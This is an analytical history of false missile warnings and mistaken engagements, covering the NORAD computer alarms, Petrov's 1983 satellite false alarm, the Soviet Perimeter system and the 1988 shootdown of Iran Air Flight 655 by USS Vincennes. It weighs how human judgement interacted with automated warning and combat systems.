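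NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on the afternoon of 6 June it reproduced the false attack. A program that NORAD had installed after the first alarm to catch a repeat did not identify this one at once. SAC's crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. Odom reported in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) that the president's command aircraft stayed where it was this time. He and Brown both said the alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference, although GAO later counted it as a threat assessment conference.

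NORAD switched to a backup computer and removed the spaces for missile counts from its line-check messages. It also installed a screen showing what it was sending to the other posts. SAC told its duty officer to check NORAD's warning against the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. Investigators blamed the chip, but Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests, and Carter marked that sentence with an exclamation mark.

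### Did the safeguards work?

Brown told Carter after the November alarm that "the systems worked as designed", because people had used independent data to overrule a computer. In June, *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) also defended the bombers' reaction. SAC had kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, but now they waited on the ground and needed time to escape an attack, so they had to prepare for take-off after any warning, however doubtful. Brown saw "no chance" that ambiguous computer data would lead to an irreversible step. Hart and Goldwater agreed that starting the engines was prudent and that the United States had not come close to nuclear war.

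A real launch had tested the same procedures in March 1980, when Soviet submarines fired missiles near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. One missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the president's command aircraft began to roll as the conference started. Five minutes later, the officers had established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom had criticized reliance on warning data, but he thought the officers had acted prudently.

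Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, was much less reassured. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he treated the alarms as "normal accidents", which complex systems tend to produce, and as symptoms of deeper faults in the design of nuclear command. He thought officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape because that was easier than admitting their organisation had failed. He also argued that safety measures can create new dangers, and the events of June 1980 support him. The false missile reports appeared in messages meant to check the lines, the search for the fault caused a second alert, and a conference called to calm everyone down led to an aircraft taking off.

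Sagan also argues that the same errors could have had worse results at another time, such as during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. If satellites had detected a test launch, it could have seemed to confirm a false attack. Brown estimated that the Soviets held about 50 to 60 tests a year. If each caused 10 minutes of uncertainty, a false alarm at a random moment would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of coinciding with one, which made this unlikely in peacetime. A crisis is more worrying because leaders would already expect an attack and both sides might be moving their forces.

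The evidence supports the officials' account better than Brown's claim that there was "no chance" of disaster. American officers quickly recognised each of the computer errors of 1979 and 1980, but those errors were relatively easy to expose because the sensors were working and had detected nothing. An error would be harder to recognise if the sensors themselves falsely reported missiles, as Soviet satellites did in 1983. Brown sounded less confident in private than in public. He told Carter that the June alarms had further weakened his trust in the computers, and that he wanted to make sure repeated false alarms did not lead people to ignore a real one.

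Congress's auditors at GAO were also more worried than the senators. They concluded in 1981 that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". GAO's head, Bowsher, testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" and that false warnings had not stopped. NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts still processed data differently, so they could reach different assessments from the same information. The Air Force had known this since 1980 and had resolved only about half of the differences. A mismatch between screens had helped to expose the error in June 1980, but officers could not rely on a mismatch as evidence of a false warning if the computers could disagree even when all of them were working.

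## How close did Soviet and Russian warning systems come to a mistaken launch?

The American computer errors of 1979 and 1980 did not affect the sensors, but the false alarm of 26 September 1983 came from a Soviet satellite. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it false, and many accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Whether he did depends largely on how his superiors would have acted on a warning they believed. Most of the evidence about this comes from people who worked in the system and described it years later.

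### How the Oko satellites looked for missiles

Soviet radars could detect a warhead only after it rose above the horizon. This gave leaders at most 15 minutes' warning, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The Soviet Union built a satellite system called Oko ("eye") to extend the warning to perhaps 30 minutes.

Podvig (2002) explains in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that Oko's sensors could detect a burning rocket motor against space but not against the earth's surface. Each satellite therefore followed an elongated orbit from which the American missile fields appeared almost on the horizon, so that a rising missile soon had empty space behind it. The low viewing angle also reduced the reflected sunlight reaching the satellite, because light from the ground or clouds had to pass through a great thickness of air,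 which absorbed much of it. The satellite sent its images to the Serpukhov-15 control centre, about 70 km south-west of Moscow, where a computer determined whether they showed a launch.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 km up. Forden and colleagues worked out that the satellite, the missile fields around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were then almost exactly in line. They suggest that high clouds over Montana reflected the sunlight as a lake does near sunset. Because the clouds were high, there was less air to absorb the glare. As different clouds caught the light, the computer reported five launches, one after another.

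The alignment of the sun and satellite can be calculated, but the paper calls the role of the clouds a guess. The Soviet military's later actions support its explanation. In 1984 the military began using an additional satellite over the eastern Atlantic, which watched the same missile fields from a very different angle so that glare could not blind both views at once. A Soviet commission also reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

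Oko had been in formal service for only nine months. Just seven of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. The satellites also carried an explosive charge that went off automatically if they lost contact with the ground. According to Podvig, 11 of the first 31 blew up this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983.

### What Petrov saw and what he reported

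The computer first reported a single launch. A few minutes later it had reported several, enough to raise the alarm to "missile attack". According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the crew then checked the equipment and software and found no fault. They also saw no missile in the satellite images, which operators could view separately from the computer's output. Petrov then telephoned the command post above his and said he considered the alarm false.

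He later gave several reasons. He did not expect an attack without warning, even though relations with Washington were very bad and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. He thought an American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had given false alarms before. Some accounts add that ground radars had detected nothing after several minutes, but this was weak evidence. The radars could detect a missile from Montana only in the second half of its flight, so they would have shown nothing for the first quarter of an hour of a real attack.

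The small number of missiles was better evidence, and invented numbers show how much it could matter. Suppose an officer thinks at first that the alarm is as likely to be real as false. Suppose also that 1 real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The chance that the alarm is real then falls from 50% to

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.5) ≈ 0.02,

or about 2%. But the result depends on what the officer believes about American plans. If 1 real attack in 5 would begin with a handful of missiles, perhaps to kill the leadership or blind the radars, the chance is about 29%, which no one could safely dismiss. Petrov's reasoning was sensible, but it rested on an assumption about the enemy that he could not check. He said in 2013 that he had never been sure the alarm was false.

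Accounts disagree about whether Petrov passed the warning on. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, reports that he defied standard procedure and refused to send the alert to Moscow. Forden and colleagues wrote that he "took no action", but thought the computer might have sent the warnings to the General Staff, the top military headquarters, because Petrov recalled its officers calling him for information. In Podvig's more recent account, the alarm went automatically to the next command post and apparently on to the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed it.

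Podvig's version is the most convincing because it explains why senior officers were already on the telephone. In this version, Petrov could not have kept the alarm from his superiors, because the system had already sent it to them. He could only decide whether to confirm it, and he refused even though the computer and the equipment checks both indicated that the attack was real. That took courage, especially as the system's designers were proud that a computer made the assessment. Petrov believed that the investigators later tried to make him a scapegoat for faults in equipment that the military had rushed into service.

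### Would a confirmed alarm have led to war?

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) states the popular view that Petrov's quick thinking "averted nuclear war" and that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have answered an American attack. The second claim is reasonable for a real attack, but to respond to a false alarm, the Soviet Union would have had to launch before any warhead landed.

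If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, it would have gone through three more command centres before any decision to act: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Officers there could still have waited for radar data. Radar stations at Olenegorsk, in the Russian Arctic, and Skrunda, in Latvia, faced the routes that missiles from the United States would take. They should have begun to detect any warheads about 15 minutes after the supposed launches. If they had detected nothing by then, that would have been strong evidence that there were no warheads.

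Podvig also reconstructs the procedure that would have followed if the General Staff had believed the warning.

1. The duty officer at the General Staff sets up a conference call that probably has to include the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
2. If they agree, they send a "preliminary command" from portable terminals called Cheget, the Russian counterpart of the American president's "football". Until they do, the peacetime settings make it physically impossible for the forces to carry out a launch order.
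3. The General Staff waits for proof of the attack, which would normally be nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
4. The leaders decide whether to order a launch. They may also decide not to, for example if only one warhead has exploded and they think it was an accident.

If this is right, the worst likely result of a mistake by Petrov would have been a preliminary command, followed by a wait for explosions that would not have come.

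The Soviet Union planned this way partly because it had no radars close to the United States, and satellites could confirm an attack but not give leaders enough extra time to decide. In the late 1960s a government commission therefore recommended riding out an attack and retaliating with whatever survived. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the military began preparing to launch while an attack was still under way, but according to Podvig, the order would still have had to wait for the first explosions.

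Other specialists are less sure that the Soviet Union would have waited. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, believed that by 1983 the whole Soviet system expected an attack and was ready to retaliate very quickly. He thought that if leaders had been told missiles were coming and had only a couple of minutes to respond, they would have decided to fire. The Russian analyst Dvorkin (2015) lists launch on warning as one of the three types of nuclear strike that emerged from the Cold War, and sees no reason to think current strategies have discarded any of them.

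Part of this disagreement is about translation. Gennady Khromov, who had worked on Soviet weapons programmes since the 1960s, told Podvig that a Russian term often translated as "launch on warning" meant a launch after some warheads had landed. This explains some of the confusion, but it doesn't show what a frightened leader would have done. Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed a launch on warning alone, but he thinks it would have been extremely risky. His account of the rules relies heavily on interviews with Khromov and on a book by Valery Yarynich, another Soviet insider, because few documents are public.

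Other Soviet alarms support Podvig. In January 1978, an officer at a radar site in the Far East ran the live computer in training mode, without telling his superiors, to show a visiting party official how the system worked. A simulated Chinese missile attack reached every command centre up to the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. This happened 22 months before simulated data caused the alarm at NORAD. In March 1979, a Soviet computer also treated the path of an American missile used for calibration as real. None of these Soviet alarms led to the retaliation procedure.

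In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one obeyed. The rest recognised the order as a mistake, but in a real crisis the same scepticism could have delayed the response to a genuine order.

Petrov's call helped his superiors reach the right conclusion, but they would probably have reached it without him, so a full nuclear war that night would have been unlikely even if he had confirmed the alarm. A more plausible danger was that Soviet leaders would have raised the readiness of their forces, the United States would have noticed, and each side would have mistaken the other's precautions for preparations to attack.

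### Perimeter, the "Dead Hand"

A country that plans to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating risks losing the leaders who would give the order. One Soviet safeguard against this was Perimeter, a communications system that could send a launch order even if the leadership in Moscow was dead. Western writers often call it the "Dead Hand" and describe it as a machine that would start a nuclear war by itself.

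In Podvig's account, people had to act before Perimeter could do anything. The leaders first had to send the preliminary command, which also gave a reserve command post conditional authority to order a launch. The reserve post then had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and that it had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. If so, it could fire command missiles, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. In flight, these would send the launch order to individual silos, bypassing every commander in between.

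The main uncertainty is what the staff of the reserve post had to do once the conditions were met. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which they could switch on in a period of danger after notifying the other side. According to the same documents, too few leaders supported the idea, and the system never operated in that mode. Someone would still have had to judge the situation before ordering a launch, but we don't know how much freedom that person had. Much of what outsiders know about the other steps comes from the recollections of Yarynich and other insiders.

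The best argument for Perimeter is that it gives leaders less reason to hurry. A leader who expects to die in the first minutes of an attack, leaving the country unable to respond, has a strong motive to launch on a warning. If he can send the preliminary command and trust others to retaliate after his death, he can wait to see whether the warning is true. If the alarm is false, no bombs explode and the conditions for a launch are never met. Perimeter could also discourage an attack on the leadership, but only if the enemy knows about it. The Soviet Union never tried to explain its procedures to the United States.

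However, Perimeter could make an error more dangerous once leaders had sent the preliminary command. That command is not a launch order, so they may send it fairly readily, perhaps because of a false alarm. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, whether from an accident or one stray missile, could then meet both remaining conditions by registering as an explosion and cutting off the General Staff. Leaders who were still alive might decide not to retaliate for a single explosion, but the staff of the reserve post could not ask them. A command missile would also bypass the intermediate headquarters, the level at which nearly every officer had ignored the mistaken order of the mid-1970s.

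Which argument is stronger depends on whether the people at the reserve post can wait, look for other signs of war and refuse to launch. If they can, Perimeter probably makes a mistaken launch less likely, because false alarms are much more common than stray nuclear explosions. A fully automatic version would lose most of that advantage, since nobody could tell an accident from an attack after the leaders were dead.

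### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

At about 9:24 a.m. Moscow time on 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,450 km. The radar at Olenegorsk detected the rocket, and by all indications the warning system raised an alarm.

In the most familiar version of the story, radar operators thought the rocket resembled a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. A single missile could have begun an attack by exploding high above Russia and blinding the radars, though Petrov had considered such a small first strike unlikely. When the rocket's stages separated, they looked like several warheads. A missile from the Barents Sea could reach Russia in about 10 minutes, and officers supposedly took eight minutes to establish that this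 one was heading out to sea. Meanwhile, President Boris Yeltsin had activated his Cheget terminal, the first known time a leader had done so in an alarm. The rocket came down near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch.

Podvig doubts Yeltsin's claim, made the next day, that he had used the terminal to talk to his military leaders. No well-informed source without a stake in the story has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the terminal to him the day after the launch. Russian news reports were unreliable from the start. The news agency Interfax reported that Russian defences had shot the rocket down, although Russia had no such defences in the area, and withdrew the story about an hour later.

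Even if Yeltsin did open the terminal, he and the military could have done no more than send the preliminary command, and no account claims that they did. The alarm was probably less dangerous than its reputation suggests. It still exposed a serious weakness, because Norway had announced the launch in advance but the notice apparently never reached the radar operators. The rocket was also much larger than any Norway had launched from the site before, so the operators' experience of earlier launches may have misled them. Norway changed its notification procedure afterwards, a much cheaper remedy than a new satellite. Oko would have been little help anyway, because it watched missile fields in the United States, not the sea off Norway.

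### Russia's warning satellites and Perimeter in 2025 and 2026

After the Soviet Union broke up, several of its warning radars were outside Russia, and most of its satellites were near the end of their lives, according to the Nautilus Institute, an American research organisation. According to post titles in the *Blog archive* of Podvig's website, Russia had lost all its warning satellites by February 2015 and launched the first of a new type, called Tundra, that November. New radars were due to close the gaps in radar coverage in 2017.

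The state of the Tundra satellites is disputed. In late December 2025, Podvig concluded in *Russian Nuclear Forces* that only one still appeared to be working. He inferred this from their orbits, because the others had stopped making the regular corrections that keep them in position. NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025) reported that Russia had launched six and that the system needs at least four. Nasha Niva, a Belarusian news outlet, quoted the space analyst Anatoly Zak, who thought sanctions and lack of money had probably prevented Russia from replacing the failed satellites.

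Colleagues questioned this conclusion, and on 1 January 2026 Podvig wrote that it might be too early to assume the satellites had failed. An Oko satellite had to hold its orbit precisely because it could detect a missile only against the space beyond the earth's edge. Tundra satellites can apparently detect missiles against the earth, so they can drift further and still work. The missed corrections may therefore mean that the satellites have failed, or only that their operators don't need to control the orbits as precisely.

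How much the loss of satellites would matter depends on how Russia would respond to a warning. In 2002 Podvig argued that the decline of the satellites was very unlikely to raise the risk of a mistake, because Soviet planners had never relied on complete warning. But Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons if it receives "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision adds a massive attack by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks this wording may be meant to keep opponents uncertain and that the old procedure probably survives, since Russia's geography has not changed. If Moscow has adopted launch on warning, a shortage of satellites is more dangerous, because Russia would have to decide whether to launch without a second kind of sensor to check the radar data.

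Even less is publicly known about Perimeter's present state. The *Blog archive* lists a post that the specialist Podvig published after 19 August 2026, titled "Is the Dead Hand back? Well, it never went away". He judges that the system still exists, but how much its staff could decide for themselves in a war remains secret.

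## Why did USS Stark not fire in 1987, and why did USS Vincennes fire in 1988?

Warship captains in the Persian Gulf in the late 1980s had less time to judge an approaching aircraft than the nuclear warning centres had to judge a missile report. Two American crews made opposite mistakes there within 14 months. On 17 May 1987 the frigate USS *Stark* did not fire at an approaching Iraqi aircraft, which hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 of the crew. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The first mistake contributed to the second, because after the attack on *Stark* the Navy told captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first.

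Both ships were in the Gulf because of the Iran-Iraq War. In March 1984 Iraq began attacking ships that carried Iran's oil, and Iran attacked ships in return. By June 1987 Iraq had made 153 of these attacks and Iran 95.

### More than an hour's warning

*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) reconstructs the attack on *Stark* from official inquiries. At 7:55 p.m. an American radar aircraft detected an unknown aircraft heading south-east, and a Saudi-American ground station identified it as an Iraqi Mirage F-1 fighter. The radar aircraft updated the Mirage's position every three to five minutes, and another American ship relayed each update to *Stark* as it arrived. The Mirage was flying lower and slower than usual, and only a handful of Iraqi aircraft had come so far south before. At 9:09 p.m., 74 minutes after the first detection, the Mirage's two Exocet missiles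 hit the frigate.

The rules of engagement did not prevent *Stark* from firing. Rules issued in 1985 allowed a captain to defend his ship against any aircraft that he judged to be showing hostile intent. They treated all Iranian and Iraqi aircraft as potentially hostile. If one came within a set distance, the ship had to ask it to identify itself, and if it did not answer, the crew had to try other ways of getting its attention.

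*Stark* radioed the Mirage twice, but the pilot later said he had heard neither call. Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, reported signs that the Iraqi air force did not make its pilots listen to the emergency frequency. Iraqi pilots also normally fired at a radar echo without looking at the ship. A procedure that began with radio calls could therefore do little to stop a pilot who was not listening and did not know whose ship he had found.

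The expectations of Stark's crew probably mattered more than the rules. Iraq was attacking Iran's trade and was not fighting the US Navy, so Iraqi fighters over the Gulf at night were familiar. In February, staff officers had told the ship that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. The attack in May fit the second description, but the warning had given the crew no way to tell a dangerous flight from a routine one.

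Once the missiles were in the air, *Stark*'s crew had no time for a long discussion. Their best chance to prepare was in the hour before the launch, when the only evidence of danger was an aircraft on an odd course.

### The revised rules

The main source for both the change in the rules and the loss of the airliner is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. One of the superiors who added comments to his report was Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer. According to Crowe, the revised rules clarified captains' authority to act against hostile intent. They stressed that captains did not have to be shot at before responding and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships and crews. In September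 1987 the United States also warned pilots that an aircraft that ignored its calls or flew in a threatening way could be at risk.

Captains could already fire first under the old rules, so the revision mainly changed the emphasis. That can still affect decisions, because a captain who gives more weight to losing his ship will fire when he is less certain of an attack.

Two other orders made it harder to establish that an aircraft was harmless. A supplement dated September 1986 called suicide attack the most serious threat and warned that it would probably come from a craft that behaved normally until the last moment. An order of May 1988 required ships to label every aircraft that came from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". This included everything that took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport on the Strait of Hormuz that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. Iran had moved at least one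 F-14 fighter there in late June, and F-14s were flying about one patrol a day. The airport had ten civilian departures scheduled for 3 July.

### What Aegis did by itself

*Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that linked a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. Aegis automatically detected aircraft and calculated their course, speed and height, and could track several hundred at once. It sent IFF queries to each aircraft every minute and exchanged tracks with other ships over a radio data link. It could also label some objects without an operator. For example, it could mark an unidentified object as an assumed enemy if it flew above 55,000 feet at more than 1,150 knots. The airliner never came near those limits, and none of the system's automatic alerts went off during the engagement.

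People had to identify an aircraft's type. In his comments on the US Department of Defense investigation, Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do this. The radar operators could not even judge an object's size, so they could not tell a large Airbus from a fighter by its echo.

The captain, Will Rogers, and his senior officers sat in front of four large screens that showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, with a label that an operator could type in. The screens could not show an aircraft's current altitude. To see that, someone had to select the aircraft and read a number on a smaller display at his own console. Rogers did not normally use his smaller display and relied on operators he considered better trained to read it.

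Firing a missile also took several people. The officer coordinating air defence had to select a weapon, the captain had to turn a key, and the missile supervisor had to authorise the launch. In the last two minutes, the supervisor pressed a button requesting a guidance radar more than 20 times without success, because the coordinator had not yet selected a weapon. The coordinator's console repeatedly displayed a prompt to do so, but he kept pressing the wrong buttons. He pressed the right one three seconds after Captain Rogers had turned the key.

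Aboard USS Vincennes, people made the decision to fire. Aegis was in semi-automatic mode, in which it tracked targets but needed human authorisation to fire. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with a command to hold fire.

### The seven minutes of Flight 655

*Vincennes* was already fighting when the airliner took off. Iranian gunboats had fired at its helicopter, and at 10:13 a.m. *Vincennes* and the frigate USS *Elmer Montgomery* opened fire on two groups of boats. Iran Air Flight 655, a regular service to Dubai, left Bandar Abbas at 10:17, 27 minutes late. It stayed within its 20-mile-wide airway, a little over three miles from the centre line, and climbed towards its assigned height of 14,000 feet. The distances and heights below come from the ship's recordings, and miles are nautical miles (1.85 km).

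| Local time | Distance (miles) | Height (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | The radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | *Vincennes* sends its first warning, on a military frequency |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14, and *Vincennes* sends its first warning on the civilian distress frequency |
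| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | *Vincennes* tells the task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles, and he agrees but tells it to warn the aircraft first |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | The frigate USS *Sides* sends a last civilian warning, and reports of a descent follow |
| 10:24:05 | just under 12 | about 12,500 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
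| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits the airliner |

Rogers knew about the aircraft for only part of this time, about three minutes and 40 seconds from first hearing of a possible threat to making his decision. Meanwhile, one of the ship's two large guns jammed with a shell inside. To keep the other pointed at the boats, an officer turned the ship hard at 30 knots, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks. An officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial one, and Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard.

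The captain of USS Vincennes had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited, because the ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. He could not wait much longer, because his missiles became less effective inside about 10 miles, and intelligence reports had warned that Iranian F-14s might carry Maverick missiles, which had a range of up to 13 miles. But a pilot had to see the target to guide a Maverick, and visibility that morning was only 8 to 10 miles.

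Crowe put the aircraft's closing speed at five to six miles a minute, so closing from 15 miles to 9 would have taken 60 to 72 seconds. Rogers turned the key well before that time was up. By Crowe's account, Rogers had 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and his decision.

### A military reply from the wrong place

The crew's belief that they faced an F-14 rested largely on one IFF reading. Flight 655 answered IFF queries throughout in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use, with the code 6760. But at about 10:20, the sailor in charge of identification reported a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. Airbus had never fitted Mode II to its airliners.

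The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The sailor's console accepted replies only from a distance he set with a control called a range gate. When he selected the airliner just after take-off, the gate was over the airport. He kept the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds as its symbol moved across his screen, but the gate stayed over the airport because it had to be moved by hand. The weather was carrying radio signals unusually far along the surface, so a reply from the runway could reach the ship. When he made his report, the airliner was 34 miles away and the airport about 47, so he may have matched the airliner with a reply from about 13 miles behind it.

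There was evidence against the reading at the time. The main computer, which matched IFF replies to individual tracks, never recorded Mode II for this aircraft. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped maintain the air picture, queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III, but he remained convinced that it was an F-14.

Crowe denied that this error was critical. He argued that an attacker could switch off his IFF or use a civilian code as camouflage, so the crew would have treated the aircraft as hostile even without the false reading. If he was right, no IFF reply could have saved the airliner, because the crew would have taken a military code as evidence of an attack and been suspicious of a civilian code or no reply.

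### Nine calls and no answer

Flight 655 answered none of the Americans' nine warnings. Five went out on the military distress frequency, though the Navy briefed arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on it. The other four went out on the civilian distress frequency. Three of these came from *Vincennes* and were addressed to an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft, with its course and speed. Fogarty concluded that such calls did not make clear which aircraft was being warned. Only the last warning, from *Sides*, also gave the aircraft's IFF code, which a pilot could have compared with his own setting. It came little more than a minute before the missiles hit.

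Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency, since he was climbing out of an airport and had to talk to two sets of air traffic controllers. Obeying a warship could also be dangerous. On 8 June, a British Airways flight had turned as USS *Halyburton* instructed and nearly collided with another airliner.

Silence was therefore weak evidence of an attack. Suppose 9 in 10 attackers would ignore the calls, and 8 in 10 airliners in this position would miss them or fail to recognise themselves. A captain who had thought an attack as likely as not should then raise his estimate only to

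0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53,

or 53%. Pointing a fire-control radar at the aircraft, which Rogers also ordered, was no better as a warning. A fighter pilot has equipment to detect such a radar, but an airliner normally has none, so its crew would simply have flown on.

The crew's recent experience made the airliner's silence seem more significant than it was. In the month before, American ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft 150 times, only twice challenging commercial aircraft. That morning an Iranian military patrol aircraft 64 miles to the west had answered *Vincennes* and promised to keep away.

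### Why the crew thought the airliner was descending

Once the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator repeatedly reported that it was descending. Crowe called this "by far the most puzzling mistake". The radar recordings and the altitudes the airliner transmitted both show that it climbed steadily until the missile hit. Three other sailors supported the coordinator's account, but it is unclear whether they reached that view independently.

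Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have read out only distances, which others took for heights, or might have confused the two numbers on his display. The reported rate of descent fits this suggestion well. General George Crist, whose Central Command was responsible for American forces in the Gulf, described it as 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly the rate someone would get by mistaking distances of 11, 10 and 9 miles for heights in thousands of feet.

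Some of the later testimony may describe what the crew saw after the ship fired. The air controller remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away, and others gave similar figures. The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after the first missile hit, while it was falling into the sea.

Rogers later offered another explanation, which Dotterway examined and supported. Each track had a four-digit number so that ships could refer to the same aircraft. *Vincennes* first gave Flight 655 the number 4474, while *Sides* reported it as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks and adopted 4131 without alerting the operators to the change. This freed 4474 for reuse, and another ship assigned it to an American A-6 attack aircraft more than 100 miles away.

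According to Rogers, when the airliner was about 20 miles away, he asked what track 4474 was doing. Someone typed the four digits instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, and so read out the figures for the A-6, which was descending and accelerating.

The recordings confirm that the number passed to another aircraft, and that someone on *Vincennes* selected it for five seconds at about the time Rogers described. Neither stress nor a confusion of distance with height explains why two sailors remembered the approaching aircraft's speed as 445 or 450 knots, or why the ship's report after the shooting gave 445. The recordings show that Flight 655 never exceeded 385 knots before the missiles hit, but the A-6 was flying at 448.

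The timing is a problem for this hypothesis. The number 4474 disappeared from the ship's system about 40 seconds after the operator looked it up. According to Fogarty, Rogers received correct heights until about 10:23:45, by which time the number had disappeared. The mix-up could explain the wrong speed, and why two sailors remembered a descent that began at about 20 miles. It is much less likely to explain the reports that continued after 15 miles.

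Fogarty's report does not settle the hypothesis, because he ruled out a confusion of tracks on the grounds that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, while the hypothesis is about the reuse of 4474. Investigators also could not recover the console actions of Rogers and the officers beside him, so nobody can check whether one of them looked up the wrong number. Rogers had an obvious interest in an explanation that involved the equipment, although he described the track number as only one piece of the puzzle.

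### Stress, displays and a missing check

The official finding was that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate data, and that stress had probably distorted how the crew used that data. Fogarty had called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist because the testimony did not match the recordings. Drawing on their advice, he suggested that the coordinator had unconsciously altered information to fit what he expected, an error called "scenario fulfilment". He also mentioned task fixation, in which people concentrate so hard on one job that they miss other information.

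There is good evidence of stress. The coordinator said he had used every gap on the internal circuit to remind the officers of the aircraft, and by the end he was reportedly shouting. But the medical team arrived only after the formal hearings had closed. Stress could also cause almost any mistake, so it does not explain why the crew reported a descent in particular, or why nobody corrected the report. Dotterway considered stress less important than the official account did, and put more weight on the lack of any check that would have exposed a confusion between two aircraft.

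The displays made such a check harder. During its last minute the airliner was climbing about 260 feet every ten seconds. To see that it was climbing, an operator had to read a number, remember it and read it again later, during a gun battle. An arrow pointing up or down beside the aircraft's symbol would have shown this at a glance. After trying a mock-up of the system, Crowe recommended that engineers look at adding such an indicator to the large screens. He also wanted the most important information shown separately from the rest. Fogarty asked for heights on the screens and for a range gate that followed the selected aircraft.

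Crist put more of the blame on how people had worked together. Rogers had placed his most trusted air defence officer beside him as an adviser and had also made him responsible for radio reports to the task force commander. A less experienced officer had taken over coordinating air defence. This arrangement weakened the check on what the operators reported. The adviser passed on a report that the aircraft was descending. He had not looked at the display directly in front of him, which would have shown it climbing. He later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

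Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, explains only part of the Vincennes crew's mistake. The crew accepted a misleading IFF reading from one console. But they then trusted one another's reports over the correct altitudes available on several consoles, an error that a reluctance to trust computers would not have prevented.

These explanations are compatible. Stress made a misreading more likely, the screens made it hard to notice, and the new seating plan removed a person who might have caught it. The screens and the seating are the more useful explanations for preventing a repeat, because a navy can change them but cannot take the stress out of battle.

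Even within the report, officers disagree about whether the false report of a descent changed the outcome. Crowe thought it unlikely that this one piece of information was decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching and still silent. Crist thought the final report of a descent might have been "pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from his combat system. Crist's view is more convincing, because Rogers had already held fire once, at 20 miles, when evidence he expected was missing. He might have waited again if someone had told him that the aircraft was climbing through 12,000 feet.

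### Who was responsible?

Fogarty found no negligence by anyone in the Navy, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because its boats had started the fighting. Crowe also called the airliner's failure to monitor the distress frequency and answer the calls "significantly negligent". That judgement is hard to reconcile with the investigation's findings that the control tower had not told the pilots about the battle, that the warnings on the civilian frequency were ambiguous, and that the aircraft was climbing normally inside its airway.

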